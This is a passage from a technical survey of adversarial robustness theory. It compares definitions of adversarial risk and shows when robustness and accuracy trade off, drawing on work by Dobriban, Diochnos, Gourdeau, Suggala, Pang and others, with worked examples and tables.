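Matching the adversary's norm to the data doesn't remove the trade-off if one class is more common than the other. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study the Gaussian classes from before, with means $\pm\mu$ and identity covariance, under an $\ell_2$ adversary. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive inputs and let $q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which is positive if they are the minority. The Bayes classifier outputs $+1$ when $x\cdot\mu\ge q/2$. For budgets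 below $\|\mu\|_2$, the optimal robust classifier outputs $+1$ when

$$x\cdot\mu\ \ge\ \frac{q/2}{1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2}.$$

If the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and both rules are the same. If one class is more common, the robust rule's boundary moves towards the rarer class, because the adversary makes the classes harder to tell apart and the rule relies more on how common each class is.

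The proof first shows that we only need to consider linear classifiers. Among all sets with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when we expand it by $\varepsilon$. Given any classifier, we can therefore replace the region where it outputs $+1$ with a half-space that negative inputs are equally likely to fall in. The adversary can push no more negative inputs into this half-space than into the original region. We do the same for the region where the classifier outputs $-1$, with the classes swapped. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the two half-spaces cover the whole space, so we can trim their overlap to form a single linear classifier. It is at least as good as the original on both risks. For a linear classifier, the attack is equivalent to moving each mean towards the other by $\varepsilon$, which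 leaves an ordinary classification problem with a known solution.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with $\|\mu\|_2=1$, a positive share of 0.2 and a budget of 0.5. The robust threshold is then 1.386, twice the Bayes threshold of 0.693.

| | Bayes threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0.112 | 0.137 |
| Adversarial risk | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Share of unperturbed positives mislabelled | 0.38 | 0.65 |

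The robust rule is 2.5 percentage points less accurate overall because it makes more errors on the rarer, positive class. It mislabels about two thirds of unperturbed positive inputs, while its accuracy on negative ones improves. If the positive class were a rare disease, these errors might be unacceptable even though the adversarial risk has fallen.

Because a linear rule can match or beat any other classifier on both risks, moving the threshold from one value to the other gives every efficient compromise between the two risks. More data or a larger network can't improve on these compromises. The result depends on the Gaussian model, and image classes aren't single Gaussians.

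A third class can also produce a trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues give another example with three Gaussian classes on a line, where the middle class makes up 30% of the inputs and each outer class makes up 35%. The Bayes classifier predicts the middle class in an interval around its mean, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower adversarial risk. They find that with three classes, the optimal robust classifier can change abruptly when the parameters of the problem change slightly.

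### Data that occupy few dimensions

The trade-off can also weaken without a change in the definition of adversarial risk. In *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) study high-dimensional data generated by a much smaller number of hidden variables. They show for Gaussian mixtures and generalized linear models that, with this structure, one classifier can be nearly optimal for both standard and adversarial risk.

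Embedding the last two-class example in a larger space shows how this works. Suppose a single hidden number $z$ has mean $+1$ for positive inputs and $-1$ for negative ones, with standard deviation 1, and the classifier sees $d$ identical copies of it. The classifier can average the copies to recover $z$. An $\ell_2$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can change the average by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, by changing every coordinate equally, so the problem is equivalent to the one-dimensional problem with that smaller budget.

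With one copy, a positive share of 0.2 and a budget of 0.5, the robust classifier has a standard risk 2.5 percentage points above the Bayes risk. With 100 copies, the effective budget is 0.05. The robust threshold on the average is 0.730, close to the Bayes threshold of 0.693, and the standard risk is only about 0.01 percentage points above the Bayes risk. The two classifiers still differ, so a trade-off remains in the strict sense, but it has almost no practical effect.

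Whether the copies reduce the trade-off depends on how the budget compares with the size of the inputs. The copies make the distance between the two classes grow with $\sqrt d$, while the $\ell_2$ budget stays fixed. But an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 0.5 can change every copy by 0.5, which moves the average by 0.5 however many copies there are, so the trade-off is as large with 100 copies as with one.

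## The case for the perturbed input's own label, and why the trade-off vanishes

The trade-offs in the last two sections all come from comparing a classifier's answers with the label of the unperturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues object that this comparison can count a correct answer as an error. In their view, an adversarial example should be an input the classifier gets wrong, so they compare each prediction with the label of the perturbed input. A classifier that equals the true rule then has no adversarial examples, whatever the perturbation budget.

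Suppose three switches control a hallway light, and flipping any one of them switches the light between on and off. A classifier predicts from the switch positions whether the light is on, so its prediction should change with every flip. With a budget of one flip, a classifier that always predicts correctly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 and an error-region risk of 0.

The rule for the light is a parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in a fixed list are 1. The table compares such a rule with a constant classifier on uniformly random bit strings, again allowing at most one bit to be flipped.

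| | True parity rule | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0 | 1/2 |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | 1 | 1/2 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 1 |

No classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk below 1/2, because we can pair strings that differ in one listed bit, just as we paired neighbouring stripes earlier. A classifier with a standard risk of 0 must match the true rule on every string, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1. The trade-off is therefore as extreme as in the striped example. Under the error-region definition there is no trade-off, because the true rule minimises both risks.

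The two definitions differ more as the adversary's budget grows. Gourdeau notes that if the adversary can reach the whole input space, a constant function minimises constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true rule still minimises error-region risk.

Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers may have to approximate error-region risk with one of the other measures, but they treat defining the risk and estimating it as separate problems.

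### What the argument assumes

Suppose every possible input has exactly one true label, including inputs that never occur in the data, and the classifier may be any function. The true rule then has an empty error region, so its standard risk and error-region risk are both 0. This holds for every distribution, metric and budget, with no margin condition. An adversarial Bayes classifier, by contrast, may have to change when the budget changes.

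Both assumptions matter. If labels are noisy, an input has no single true label, and the definition needs a substitute, such as a Bayes classifier's label. If the learner has to choose from a set of classifiers that leaves out the true rule, a trade-off can return.

For example, let $x$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$, let the adversary move it by at most 0.1, and suppose only two classifiers are available. One is wrong on a single interval of length 0.1. The other is wrong on two intervals, each of length 0.04, that lie far apart. None of the intervals is near the ends of the range, so the adversary can reach each one from up to 0.1 away on either side.

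| | One interval of errors | Two intervals of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Error-region risk | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The classifier with two intervals is more accurate but less robust, because its errors are scattered, so more inputs can be perturbed into one. The trade-off disappears only when the true rule is one of the candidates.

### Neither risk bounds the other

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that neither risk is always at least as large as the other, so a low value of one doesn't guarantee a low value of the other. The hallway light example shows how far apart the two can be.

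Suppose the data contain only two inputs, all switches down (000, light off) and all switches up (111, light on). The parity rule labels both correctly, and so does a majority vote of the three bits.

| | Parity | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0 | 0 |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | 1 | 0 |
| Error-region risk, if parity is the truth | 0 | 1 |

One flip never changes the majority, so the majority rule keeps the original label throughout both balls. That label is wrong at each of the neighbouring points, because one flip always changes the light. Each definition gives a perfect score to one rule and the worst possible score to the other.

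The better choice depends on what the bits represent. If 000 and 111 were each a single bit sent three times over a noisy line, a flipped bit would be an error, and the receiver should use the majority vote. But if the bits are switches and someone wants to know whether the hallway is lit, a flipped bit is a real change.

Neither definition produces a trade-off on these data, since under each, some rule minimises both standard and adversarial risk. Many classifiers have a standard risk of 0 here, but most of them are not robust in the error-region sense, so accuracy on the data does not guarantee robustness even without a trade-off.

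### The definitions compared on conjunctions

The earlier comparison on monotone conjunctions (rules that output 1 when every listed bit is 1) used two of Diochnos and colleagues' formulas. Their full set of results on the average number of flips an attack needs, for a learned list of $|h|$ bits and a different true list of $|c|$ bits, is:

| Definition | Average number of flips | $\lvert h\rvert=100$, $\lvert c\rvert=10$ |
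|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $\lvert h\rvert/2+2^{-\lvert h\rvert}$ | about 50 |
| Constant in the ball | between $\lvert h\rvert/4$ and $\lvert h\rvert+1/2$ | between 25 and 100.5 |
| Error region | between $\min(\lvert h\rvert,\lvert c\rvert)/16$ and $1+\min(\lvert h\rvert,\lvert c\rvert)$ | between 0.6 and 11 |

If the learned list contains all ten true bits, an attack takes about five flips on average, one for each true bit that is 0. It never takes more than 11, and it needs the eleventh only in the rare case where all 90 unnecessary bits are already 1.

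The contrast is starker if we fix the budget and look at the risk. The prediction-change risk under a budget of $r\ge1$ flips is

$$2^{-|h|}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{|h|}{i},$$

because the adversary needs as many flips as there are zeros among the listed bits. With 100 listed bits and a budget of 11, this is about $10^{-16}$. The constant-in-the-ball risk is about 0.001, nearly all of it from the one string in 1,024 that satisfies the true list and that the learned rule mislabels without any attack. The error-region risk is 1. By the first two measures the learned rule is almost perfectly robust, yet the adversary can make it give a wrong answer every time.

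Diochnos and colleagues also tested learning algorithms. One of them, Find-S, starts with every bit on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. They trained it on 7,232 strings of 100 bits. If the true list had 20 or more bits, examples labelled 1 were so rare that the training set almost never contained one, and the learned list kept all 100 bits. Its standard risk was below $10^{-4}$ on average, and it withstood about 50 flips by the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball measures. By the error-region measure, it withstood only about half as many flips as there were bits on the true list, or roughly 10 for a list of 20. With eight or fewer true bits, Find-S recovered the true rule exactly, so no number of flips could cause an error by the error-region measure.

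A second algorithm, from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolution as a form of learning, never produced a list longer than the true one. Its three robustness figures were close whenever the true list had 20 or more bits. So how much the choice of definition matters depends on the learner as well as the task.

### How an imperfect classifier fares

A reader can accept the argument so far and still find it unhelpful, because the classifier that avoids the trade-off is the ground truth itself, which training rarely recovers exactly. Engineers need to know how an imperfect classifier behaves, and Diochnos and colleagues themselves proved a discouraging result about that.

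Suppose inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. If $n$ is large, an adversary who can flip about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits can raise the error to 50%, and one who can flip $2.34\sqrt n$ bits can raise it to 99%. Both results hold for every true rule and every classifier with that initial error. Slightly larger constants, 1.52 and 3.04, work for every $n$. For strings of 10,000 bits, 117 flips are enough to reach 50%, although two random strings of that length differ in about 5,000 places.

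The proof starts from the error region, the set of strings that the classifier mislabels. An adversary with a budget of $r$ succeeds on exactly the strings within $r$ flips of this set, so the error-region risk is the probability of the set after we expand it by $r$. The proof then bounds how slowly a set can grow. Among shapes of equal area in the plane, a disc gains the least area when we add a border of fixed width. Similarly, Harper proved in 1966 that among all sets of bit strings of a given size, a Hamming ball grows the slowest. A Hamming ball contains every string within some distance of a central string.

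The classifier's errors are therefore hardest to reach if they form a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with at most $k$ ones. The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal, with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$. To contain 1% of all strings, the ball must stop 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about $n/2-1.16\sqrt n$ ones. Each flip lets the adversary start from a string with one more 1. After $1.16\sqrt n$ flips the expanded ball reaches the mean and contains half of all strings, and after twice as many it contains 99%. In general, for a standard risk of $\mu$ and large $n$,

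$$\text{error-region risk}\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{2r}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$.

Greater accuracy helps little. If the standard risk falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the perturbation budget that the formula gives for reaching 50% adversarial risk only about doubles, from $1.16\sqrt n$ to $2.38\sqrt n$.

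Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result beyond random bits. They call a space of inputs concentrated if most inputs lie close to any set that has at least half of the probability. If the error region in such a space has a fixed positive probability, at least half of the space is close to it and nearly all of the space is close to that half, so an adversary can push a typical input into the error region with a small change. Spaces of Gaussian inputs, of points on a high-dimensional sphere and of inputs made of many independent parts are all concentrated. For $n$ independent parts, changing on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them is enough. The constants are worse than those for bit strings, because the proof doesn't rely on knowing which sets grow most slowly.

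These results don't settle the question for photographs, because Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are concentrated, and Diochnos and colleagues say their bound doesn't cover image distributions. Both mention a possible way to extend the bounds to images, which Fawzi and colleagues had suggested. If a smooth generative model turned Gaussian random numbers into realistic photographs, small changes to the numbers would make small changes to the photographs, and bounds for Gaussian inputs might apply to photographs too.

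Going back to the original label would not help an imperfect classifier on random bit strings. By the same calculation, if a classifier gives each of two labels to at least 1% of strings, about $2.33\sqrt n$ flips can change its prediction on at least 98% of inputs, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is at least 0.98. This bound applies even to the true rule. Under the error-region definition, a classifier with no errors still has zero risk.

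### What random examples leave undetermined

Whether a learner can get rid of its errors depends on what it sees. In the earlier example of strings whose first two bits always agree, the true rule copies one of those bits, and the data can't show which. Gourdeau and colleagues explain the damage with an inequality for error-region risk $R$. For any two rules $c_1$ and $c_2$ and any classifier $h$,

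$$R(c_1,c_2)\ \le\ R(h,c_1)+R(h,c_2).$$

Where the two rules disagree, $h$ can match only one of them, so it is wrong if the other is true. In the example, one flip always makes the rules disagree, so the left-hand side is 1, which gives the earlier lower bound of 1/2. More data or computing power would not help. Standard learning is easy here, since both rules have a standard risk of 0.

Gourdeau and colleagues' general proof uses distributions that give every string a positive probability, so the problem doesn't depend on the odd data in the example, where strings with unequal first bits never occur. They take two rules that agree on a string $z$ but disagree after a certain bit of $z$ is flipped. Then they choose a distribution in which every bit that matters to either rule almost always has the same value as in $z$. Unless the sample is enormous, the rules will probably agree on all of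 it, yet the adversary can make them disagree on nearly every new input by flipping one bit.

Even for uniformly random strings, a large enough budget can defeat the learner. Suppose the budget is $\rho$ and the true rule is one of two monotone conjunctions, each over its own list of $2\rho$ bits, with no bit on both lists. A random string satisfies a given conjunction with probability only $2^{-2\rho}$, so a moderate sample will probably contain no string that satisfies either one, and every training label will be 0 under both rules. But at least half of all strings already have $\rho$ or more of the bits on a given list set to 1. The adversary can satisfy that conjunction by setting the rest, and the other rule will still almost always output 0. Because the lists share no bits, the adversary can satisfy at least one of the conjunctions on at least three quarters of all strings. The two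 rules therefore have an error-region risk of at least about 3/4 with respect to each other, and by the inequality any classifier has a risk of at least about 3/8 under one of them.

With a budget of 10, both lists have 20 bits, and a random string satisfies a given list about once in a million. A sample of 360,000 strings has at least a 50% chance of containing no string that satisfies either list. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to prove a lower bound. For any constant $\kappa<2$ and long enough strings, a robust learner with budget $\rho$ needs at least $2^{\kappa\rho}$ examples. If the budget grows faster than $\log n$, this number grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, which is more data than learning theorists usually consider feasible.

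Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that Find-S is enough for budgets up to a constant multiple of $\log n$. If the true list is short, examples labelled 1 are common enough to eliminate every unnecessary bit, and the learner recovers the true rule exactly. If the list is long, a random string almost always has more zeros on it than the adversary can flip, so the true label is 0 throughout the ball. The learned rule also outputs 0 there, because its list contains the true one. The learner can fail only when the true list is too long to recover from the sample but short enough that the adversary can flip all the zeros on it.

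For strings of 1,000 bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 10. At that budget, the hard lists have about 20 bits, and roughly one example in $n^2$, or one in a million, satisfies such a list. At a budget of $\sqrt n\approx32$, the hard lists have 64 bits, and about one example in $10^{19}$ satisfies one.

The positive result also covers non-uniform distributions, as long as flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues extended it to decision lists, sequences of if-then rules that each test at most $k$ bits, for budgets of $\log n$ flips. Their robust learner is an ordinary learner that runs until its standard risk is very low. They prove that if the set of inputs on which two decision lists disagree is improbable enough, it stays improbable after adding every input within $\log n$ flips of it. The guarantee is theoretical, since even for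 $k=2$ and uniform data, the bound on the number of examples is a polynomial of degree in the tens of thousands. They leave open whether every ordinary learner that needs only a feasible amount of data is robust in this way on uniform strings, though the results for all the classes of rules studied up to then suggested that it is.

### Hard to find, or impossible to combine?

Defenders of the error-region definition can reply that all these results are limits on learning. They show how hard it is to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but the true rule is always such a classifier. In the bound for uniform strings, accuracy even helps robustness, because the adversary needs more flips when the standard risk is lower.

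Gourdeau and colleagues construct an example that separates the difficulty of finding such a classifier from any conflict between robustness and accuracy. They start with a labelling rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, assuming such rules exist. They then build new inputs by writing each bit $2k+1$ times and adding the correct label as a final bit. The new true rule takes a majority vote within each block of copies, applies the original rule to the results and ignores the final bit.

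An adversary with a budget of $k$ flips can't change any of the majorities, so the true label is constant throughout the ball. The true rule therefore has zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk under both the constant-in-the-ball and the error-region definitions. A learner can also reach zero standard risk by copying the last bit, but the adversary can always flip that bit. To be robust, the learner would have to solve the original problem. Robustness is therefore computationally hard to achieve on this distribution, even though accuracy is easy and there is no trade-off between them under either definition.

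In practice, however, people choose among the classifiers they can find. If the easy ones copy the last bit and the robust ones can't be found, the existence of an ideal classifier helps them little. The reply is correct about what "trade-off" should mean, but it is compatible with a loss of accuracy in trained networks.

### Learners that can ask for labels

If the obstacle is missing information, membership queries should remove it, because they let the learner choose any input and ask for its true label. In the example with two agreeing bits, one query about a string whose first two bits differ reveals the true rule. For a monotone conjunction on $n$ bits, the learner queries, for each bit, the string of all ones with only that bit set to 0. The label is 0 exactly when that bit is in the conjunction, so $n$ queries recover the rule, and the error-region risk is then 0 at every budget.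 Parity functions also need only $n$ queries.

Queries about arbitrary inputs may be unrealistic, because many of those inputs would be meaningless. Gourdeau's thesis therefore considers learners that can ask only about points near their training examples. For conjunctions on uniform strings, asking for the labels of individual nearby points doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the budget. A nearby string is informative only if it satisfies the whole conjunction, and the learner doesn't know which bits to set.

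A stronger kind of query does help. The learner proposes a classifier and asks whether it agrees with the true rule everywhere within a radius $\lambda$ of a training example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a point where the two differ. Gourdeau proves that when $\lambda$ equals the adversary's budget, robust learning becomes possible without any assumption about the distribution. When $\lambda$ is even slightly smaller, such learning is impossible for many rule classes, because two rules can differ only at points within the adversary's budget but outside the radius the queries cover.

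For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, no finite number of queries is always enough. Gourdeau gets a finite bound by limiting the adversary's precision, so that a point counts as a counterexample only if the classifier and the true rule disagree on a small ball around it.

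## The case for counting only label-preserving perturbations

Error-region risk still requires a classifier to predict the true label of a perturbed input, even when the perturbation changes that label. Suggala and colleagues set a weaker requirement, counting only perturbations that preserve the true label. If a perturbation turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, they don't regard it as an attack, so the classifier's answer to the new picture doesn't count for or against it. They start from the common belief that people classify images accurately and aren't fooled by small changes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

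The label-preserving risk counts an input only if the classifier agrees with the reference classifier on that input and the ball around it contains a point that the reference classifier puts in the same class as the input but the classifier does not.

The hallway light shows how this definition differs from the others. Flipping any one switch changes the true label, so an adversary with a budget of one flip has no label-preserving perturbation, and every classifier has a risk of 0. With two flips, the adversary can turn 000 into 011. The light stays off, but a majority vote of the switches predicts that it is on. If the data contain only 000 and 111, the majority vote is perfectly accurate, but its label-preserving risk rises from 0 to 1 when the budget increases from one flip to two.

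### Why the trade-off disappears

Suppose the reference is itself a Bayes classifier. Suggala and colleagues think this is reasonable when people both supply the labels and set the standard for robustness. Their Theorem 1 concerns the classifiers that minimise

$$R_{\text{nat}}(h)+\lambda R_{\text{lp}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is standard risk, $R_{\text{lp}}$ is label-preserving risk and $\lambda\ge0$. If $h$ can be any measurable function, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier.

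The reference has a label-preserving risk of 0, because the only perturbations counted are those that leave its label unchanged. No classifier can have a lower one, since the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. The reference also has the lowest possible standard risk. Any classifier that isn't a Bayes classifier has a higher standard risk, so its total risk is higher than the reference's and it can't be a minimiser.

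This argument holds for every budget and every $\lambda$, without the margin condition that Suggala and colleagues require for the same conclusion when the original label is the standard.

For the logistic loss, the theorem again requires the probability of label $+1$ to differ from 1/2 by more than some fixed $\gamma>0$ at almost every input. Its proof uses the same shift as the proof under the margin condition, applied wherever the scores favour the more probable label by less than $\ln\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$ (about 0.85 if $\gamma=0.2$). Here the shift can't increase the adversarial part of the loss even without a margin, because the adversary can only reach points where the reference has the same label.

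Suggala and colleagues conclude that if there is only one Bayes classifier, ordinary training is enough in principle. However, this can depend on how the classifier labels points that never occur in the data. In the single-threshold example, relabelling just the point 0.5 raises the label-preserving risk from 0 to 0.1 without changing the standard risk.

### When the reference makes mistakes

The trade-off can return if the reference isn't a Bayes classifier. In the earlier single-threshold example, $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the true label changes at 0. If the reference changes its label at 0.1 instead, it mislabels the inputs between 0 and 0.1, which have probability 0.05.

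With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move any input between $-0.1$ and 0 into this stretch. The reference still outputs $-1$ there, but the true rule outputs $+1$, so these moves count as successful attacks on the true rule. The true rule has a standard risk of 0 and a label-preserving risk of 0.05. The reference has a standard risk of 0.05 and a label-preserving risk of 0, and no classifier achieves 0 on both.

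The joint objective is lower for the true rule when $\lambda$ is below 1 and for the reference when $\lambda$ is above 1. Suggala and colleagues describe the same pattern in general, with the minimiser staying close to a Bayes classifier when $\lambda$ is small and moving towards the reference when it is large. With a larger budget, the reference becomes the better of the two at a smaller $\lambda$. At a budget of 0.3, the true rule's label-preserving risk is 0.15, so the reference has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

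### Accurate classifiers that are still fragile

Theorem 1 describes exact minimisers over all measurable functions, so it does not show that adversarial training is unnecessary. Suggala and colleagues prove three further results about classifiers that are not such minimisers or that tie for best accuracy. All three use two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\pm w^*$, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, and the sign of $w^*\cdot x$ as the reference.

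In Theorem 5, the learner can use only half of the coordinates, although all are equally informative. The best linear classifier it can find has a standard risk of 0.159, within 0.1 of the Bayes risk of 0.079. The adversary lowers the coordinates this classifier uses and raises the rest by the same amount. This lowers the classifier's score but doesn't change the reference's score, because the reference weights all coordinates equally.

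The budget this requires is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.057 is enough to flip nearly every input on which the two classifiers agree. Suggala and colleagues state that the label-preserving risk exceeds 0.95, but under their own definition it can't exceed about 0.87, because the two classifiers disagree on about 13% of inputs before any attack. The budget is also four times the mean of each coordinate, so an adversary could make the classes indistinguishable, and no classifier would do better than chance under the original-label definition.

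Theorem 6 is more worrying because it involves only a small change relative to the distance between the classes. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of $\pm2.2$ and 10,000 others contain only noise. A classifier gives the useful coordinate its correct weight of 2.2, but gives each noise coordinate a weight of $0.01$ or $-0.01$. Its standard risk is 0.023, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.014.

If the adversary moves each useless coordinate by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score changes by $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.1=10$. The average score of a positive input is about 4.8, so the adversary can flip the classifier's answer on about 97% of inputs. The reference ignores the useless coordinates, so its label doesn't change. The classifier also does badly when judged against the original label. Its constant-in-the-ball risk at this budget is about 0.99, compared with 0.018 for the Bayes classifier.

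In Theorem 7, even a classifier with the lowest possible standard risk is fragile. Here the extra coordinates are exactly 0 in all the data. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and changes each weight in proportion to the values of its coordinate, so it never touches the weights on the unused ones. The trained classifier can match the reference on every input that occurs, but an adversary can use the leftover weights to change its answer. If there are enough unused coordinates, a small budget gives a label-preserving risk of at least 0.95. (The printed theorem gives the standard risk as 0, which must mean the excess over the Bayes risk, since the classes overlap.)

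In the last two cases, removing the useless weights makes the classifier robust without reducing its accuracy, and adversarial training encourages this. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Suggala and colleagues show that the extra loss from an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so shrinking unneeded weights lowers this bound. In Theorem 5, by contrast, the learner lacks half of the useful coordinates. Relying on even fewer can make its classifier more robust but also makes it less accurate, so there is a trade-off among the classifiers it can choose from.

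### Matching the data's own probabilities

Training directly on label-preserving risk would require evaluating the reference at perturbed points. Suggala and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest using a strong pre-trained network as a stand-in for the reference. Pang and colleagues instead compare the model with the data's label probabilities.

Let $p(\cdot\mid x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels at $x$ and $q(\cdot\mid x)$ the probabilities that a network outputs. The usual robust error, in the form that Pang and colleagues analyse, is

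$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 only if they are equal. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, changes one symbol:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

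The perturbation ball stays the same size, but the target now varies within it. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of 0, so it is optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

For example, suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, and the adversary can turn either into the other. The label $+1$ has probability 0.9 at one and 0.6 at the other. We compare a model that outputs these true probabilities with a smoother one that outputs 0.75 for both inputs.

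| | True probabilities | 0.75 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Usual robust error | 0.269 | 0.063 |
| Self-consistent robust error | 0 | 0.072 |

The usual robust error is lower for the smoother model, even though that model's probabilities are wrong. But both models predict $+1$ for both inputs, so they have the same standard risk and the same constant-in-the-ball risk. SCORE therefore resolves a conflict between probabilities, which can exist without a conflict between labels.

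Pang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities and 60,000 training examples. A small network trained on the usual robust error learned probabilities that differed from the true ones, while the same network trained on SCORE learned probabilities close to them.

For real data, nobody knows $p$. Training on SCORE also requires knowing how $p$ changes as the input changes, and the team's attempts to estimate this were too noisy to use easily. They therefore looked for a bound that doesn't require it. If a true distance $\mathcal D$, which obeys the triangle inequality, replaces the KL divergence in both errors, then

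$$\big|R_{\text{usual}}-C\big|\ \le\ R_{\text{SCORE}}\ \le\ R_{\text{usual}}+C,$$

where $C$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at $x$ and those at any $x'$ in the ball.

The upper bound justifies training on the usual error as a substitute for SCORE, but the lower bound shows that training on it for too long can raise SCORE. In the two-input example, let the distance be the difference in the probability of $+1$, so that $C=0.3$. The true probabilities have a usual error of exactly 0.3 and a SCORE of 0. The smoother model halves the usual error to 0.15 but has a SCORE of 0.15. In a one-dimensional experiment with $C\approx0.12$, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose, while the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why adversarially trained networks overfit, but don't call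 the explanation conclusive. They can't compute $C$ for real datasets, so the bound can't be used to decide when to stop training.

Plain distances worked poorly in practice, and Pang and colleagues settled on the squared difference between probabilities, for which they prove a related bound. Their method is ordinary adversarial training, or TRADES, with this squared error in place of the KL divergence. These are some of their 2022 results with TRADES, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

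| Network and dataset | Loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | squared error | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | earlier method | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | squared error | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | earlier method | 60.5% | 33.5% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | squared error | 64.0% | 33.7% |

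The WRN networks are larger and were also trained on a million artificial images from a generative model. The squared error improved standard accuracy by 2 to 3.5 percentage points in these comparisons, with little change in robustness. With plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, however, it raised robust accuracy by one percentage point and slightly lowered standard accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from tuning rather than the new loss. With the squared error used throughout, lowering TRADES's tuning parameter from 6 to 3 raised the standard accuracy of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 88.6% and barely affected robust accuracy. The figures are also old. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 *VanillaBench* comparison has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of about 75%, compared with 88.6% and 63.7% for the most robust model that Pang and colleagues trained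 at this budget.

Pang and colleagues kept the usual benchmark score for evaluation. Like the benchmark designers, they assume that the most probable label stays the same within the ball, even if its probability changes. But this assumption implies the margin condition, under which Suggala and colleagues had already shown that the original-label definition has no trade-off either. SCORE's contribution is therefore to the training loss. It doesn't settle whether the labels of photographs are constant at benchmark budgets.

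### Letting the radius depend on the input

Other researchers have changed the size or shape of the ball. A fixed budget is the same for every input, although some inputs lie much closer to the other class than others. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with two pairs of points in the plane, where the points in each pair have opposite labels. The left pair, $(-1,0.9)$ and $(-1,1.1)$, are 0.2 apart, while the right pair, $(1,0.9)$ and $(1,2)$, are 1.1 apart. A fixed budget above 0.1 creates a conflict on the left. At a budget of 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal, even though it passes needlessly close to $(1,0.9)$.

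A small enough fixed budget can still reduce accuracy only slightly. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if a suitable Bayes classifier changes its label within the ball for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs, every adversarial Bayes classifier has a standard risk within $\alpha$ of the Bayes risk. But they construct distributions on which a slightly larger budget makes the Bayes and adversarial Bayes classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

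Their alternative starts with what they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. It predicts the more probable label wherever data occur, and elsewhere copies the label of the nearest region that contains data. For each input, they take the largest ball around it on which this classifier keeps one label. Under their adaptive robust loss, a classifier errs if it mislabels the input or changes its label anywhere in that ball. The canonical classifier never changes its label there, so its adaptive risk equals its standard risk, and it minimises both.

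This loss depends on the unknown Bayes classifier as well as on $h$ and the labelled example, so Chowdhury and Urner don't consider it a valid loss function in the technical sense. Their practical version replaces the unknown radius with a multiple $c$ of the distance from each training example to the nearest example of another class. If $c$ is at most 1/2, the balls around examples with different labels can't overlap. They add random points from each ball to the training set and give them the label of the example at its centre.

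They prove that with $c=1/2$ and noise-free labels, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still becomes as accurate as we like as the sample grows. The guarantee covers accuracy but not adaptive risk, and the sample size it requires grows very quickly with the dimension. If 10% of inputs lie within 0.1 of a change of label and we want an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, the formula gives about 66,000 examples in two dimensions and about $2\times10^{21}$ in ten.

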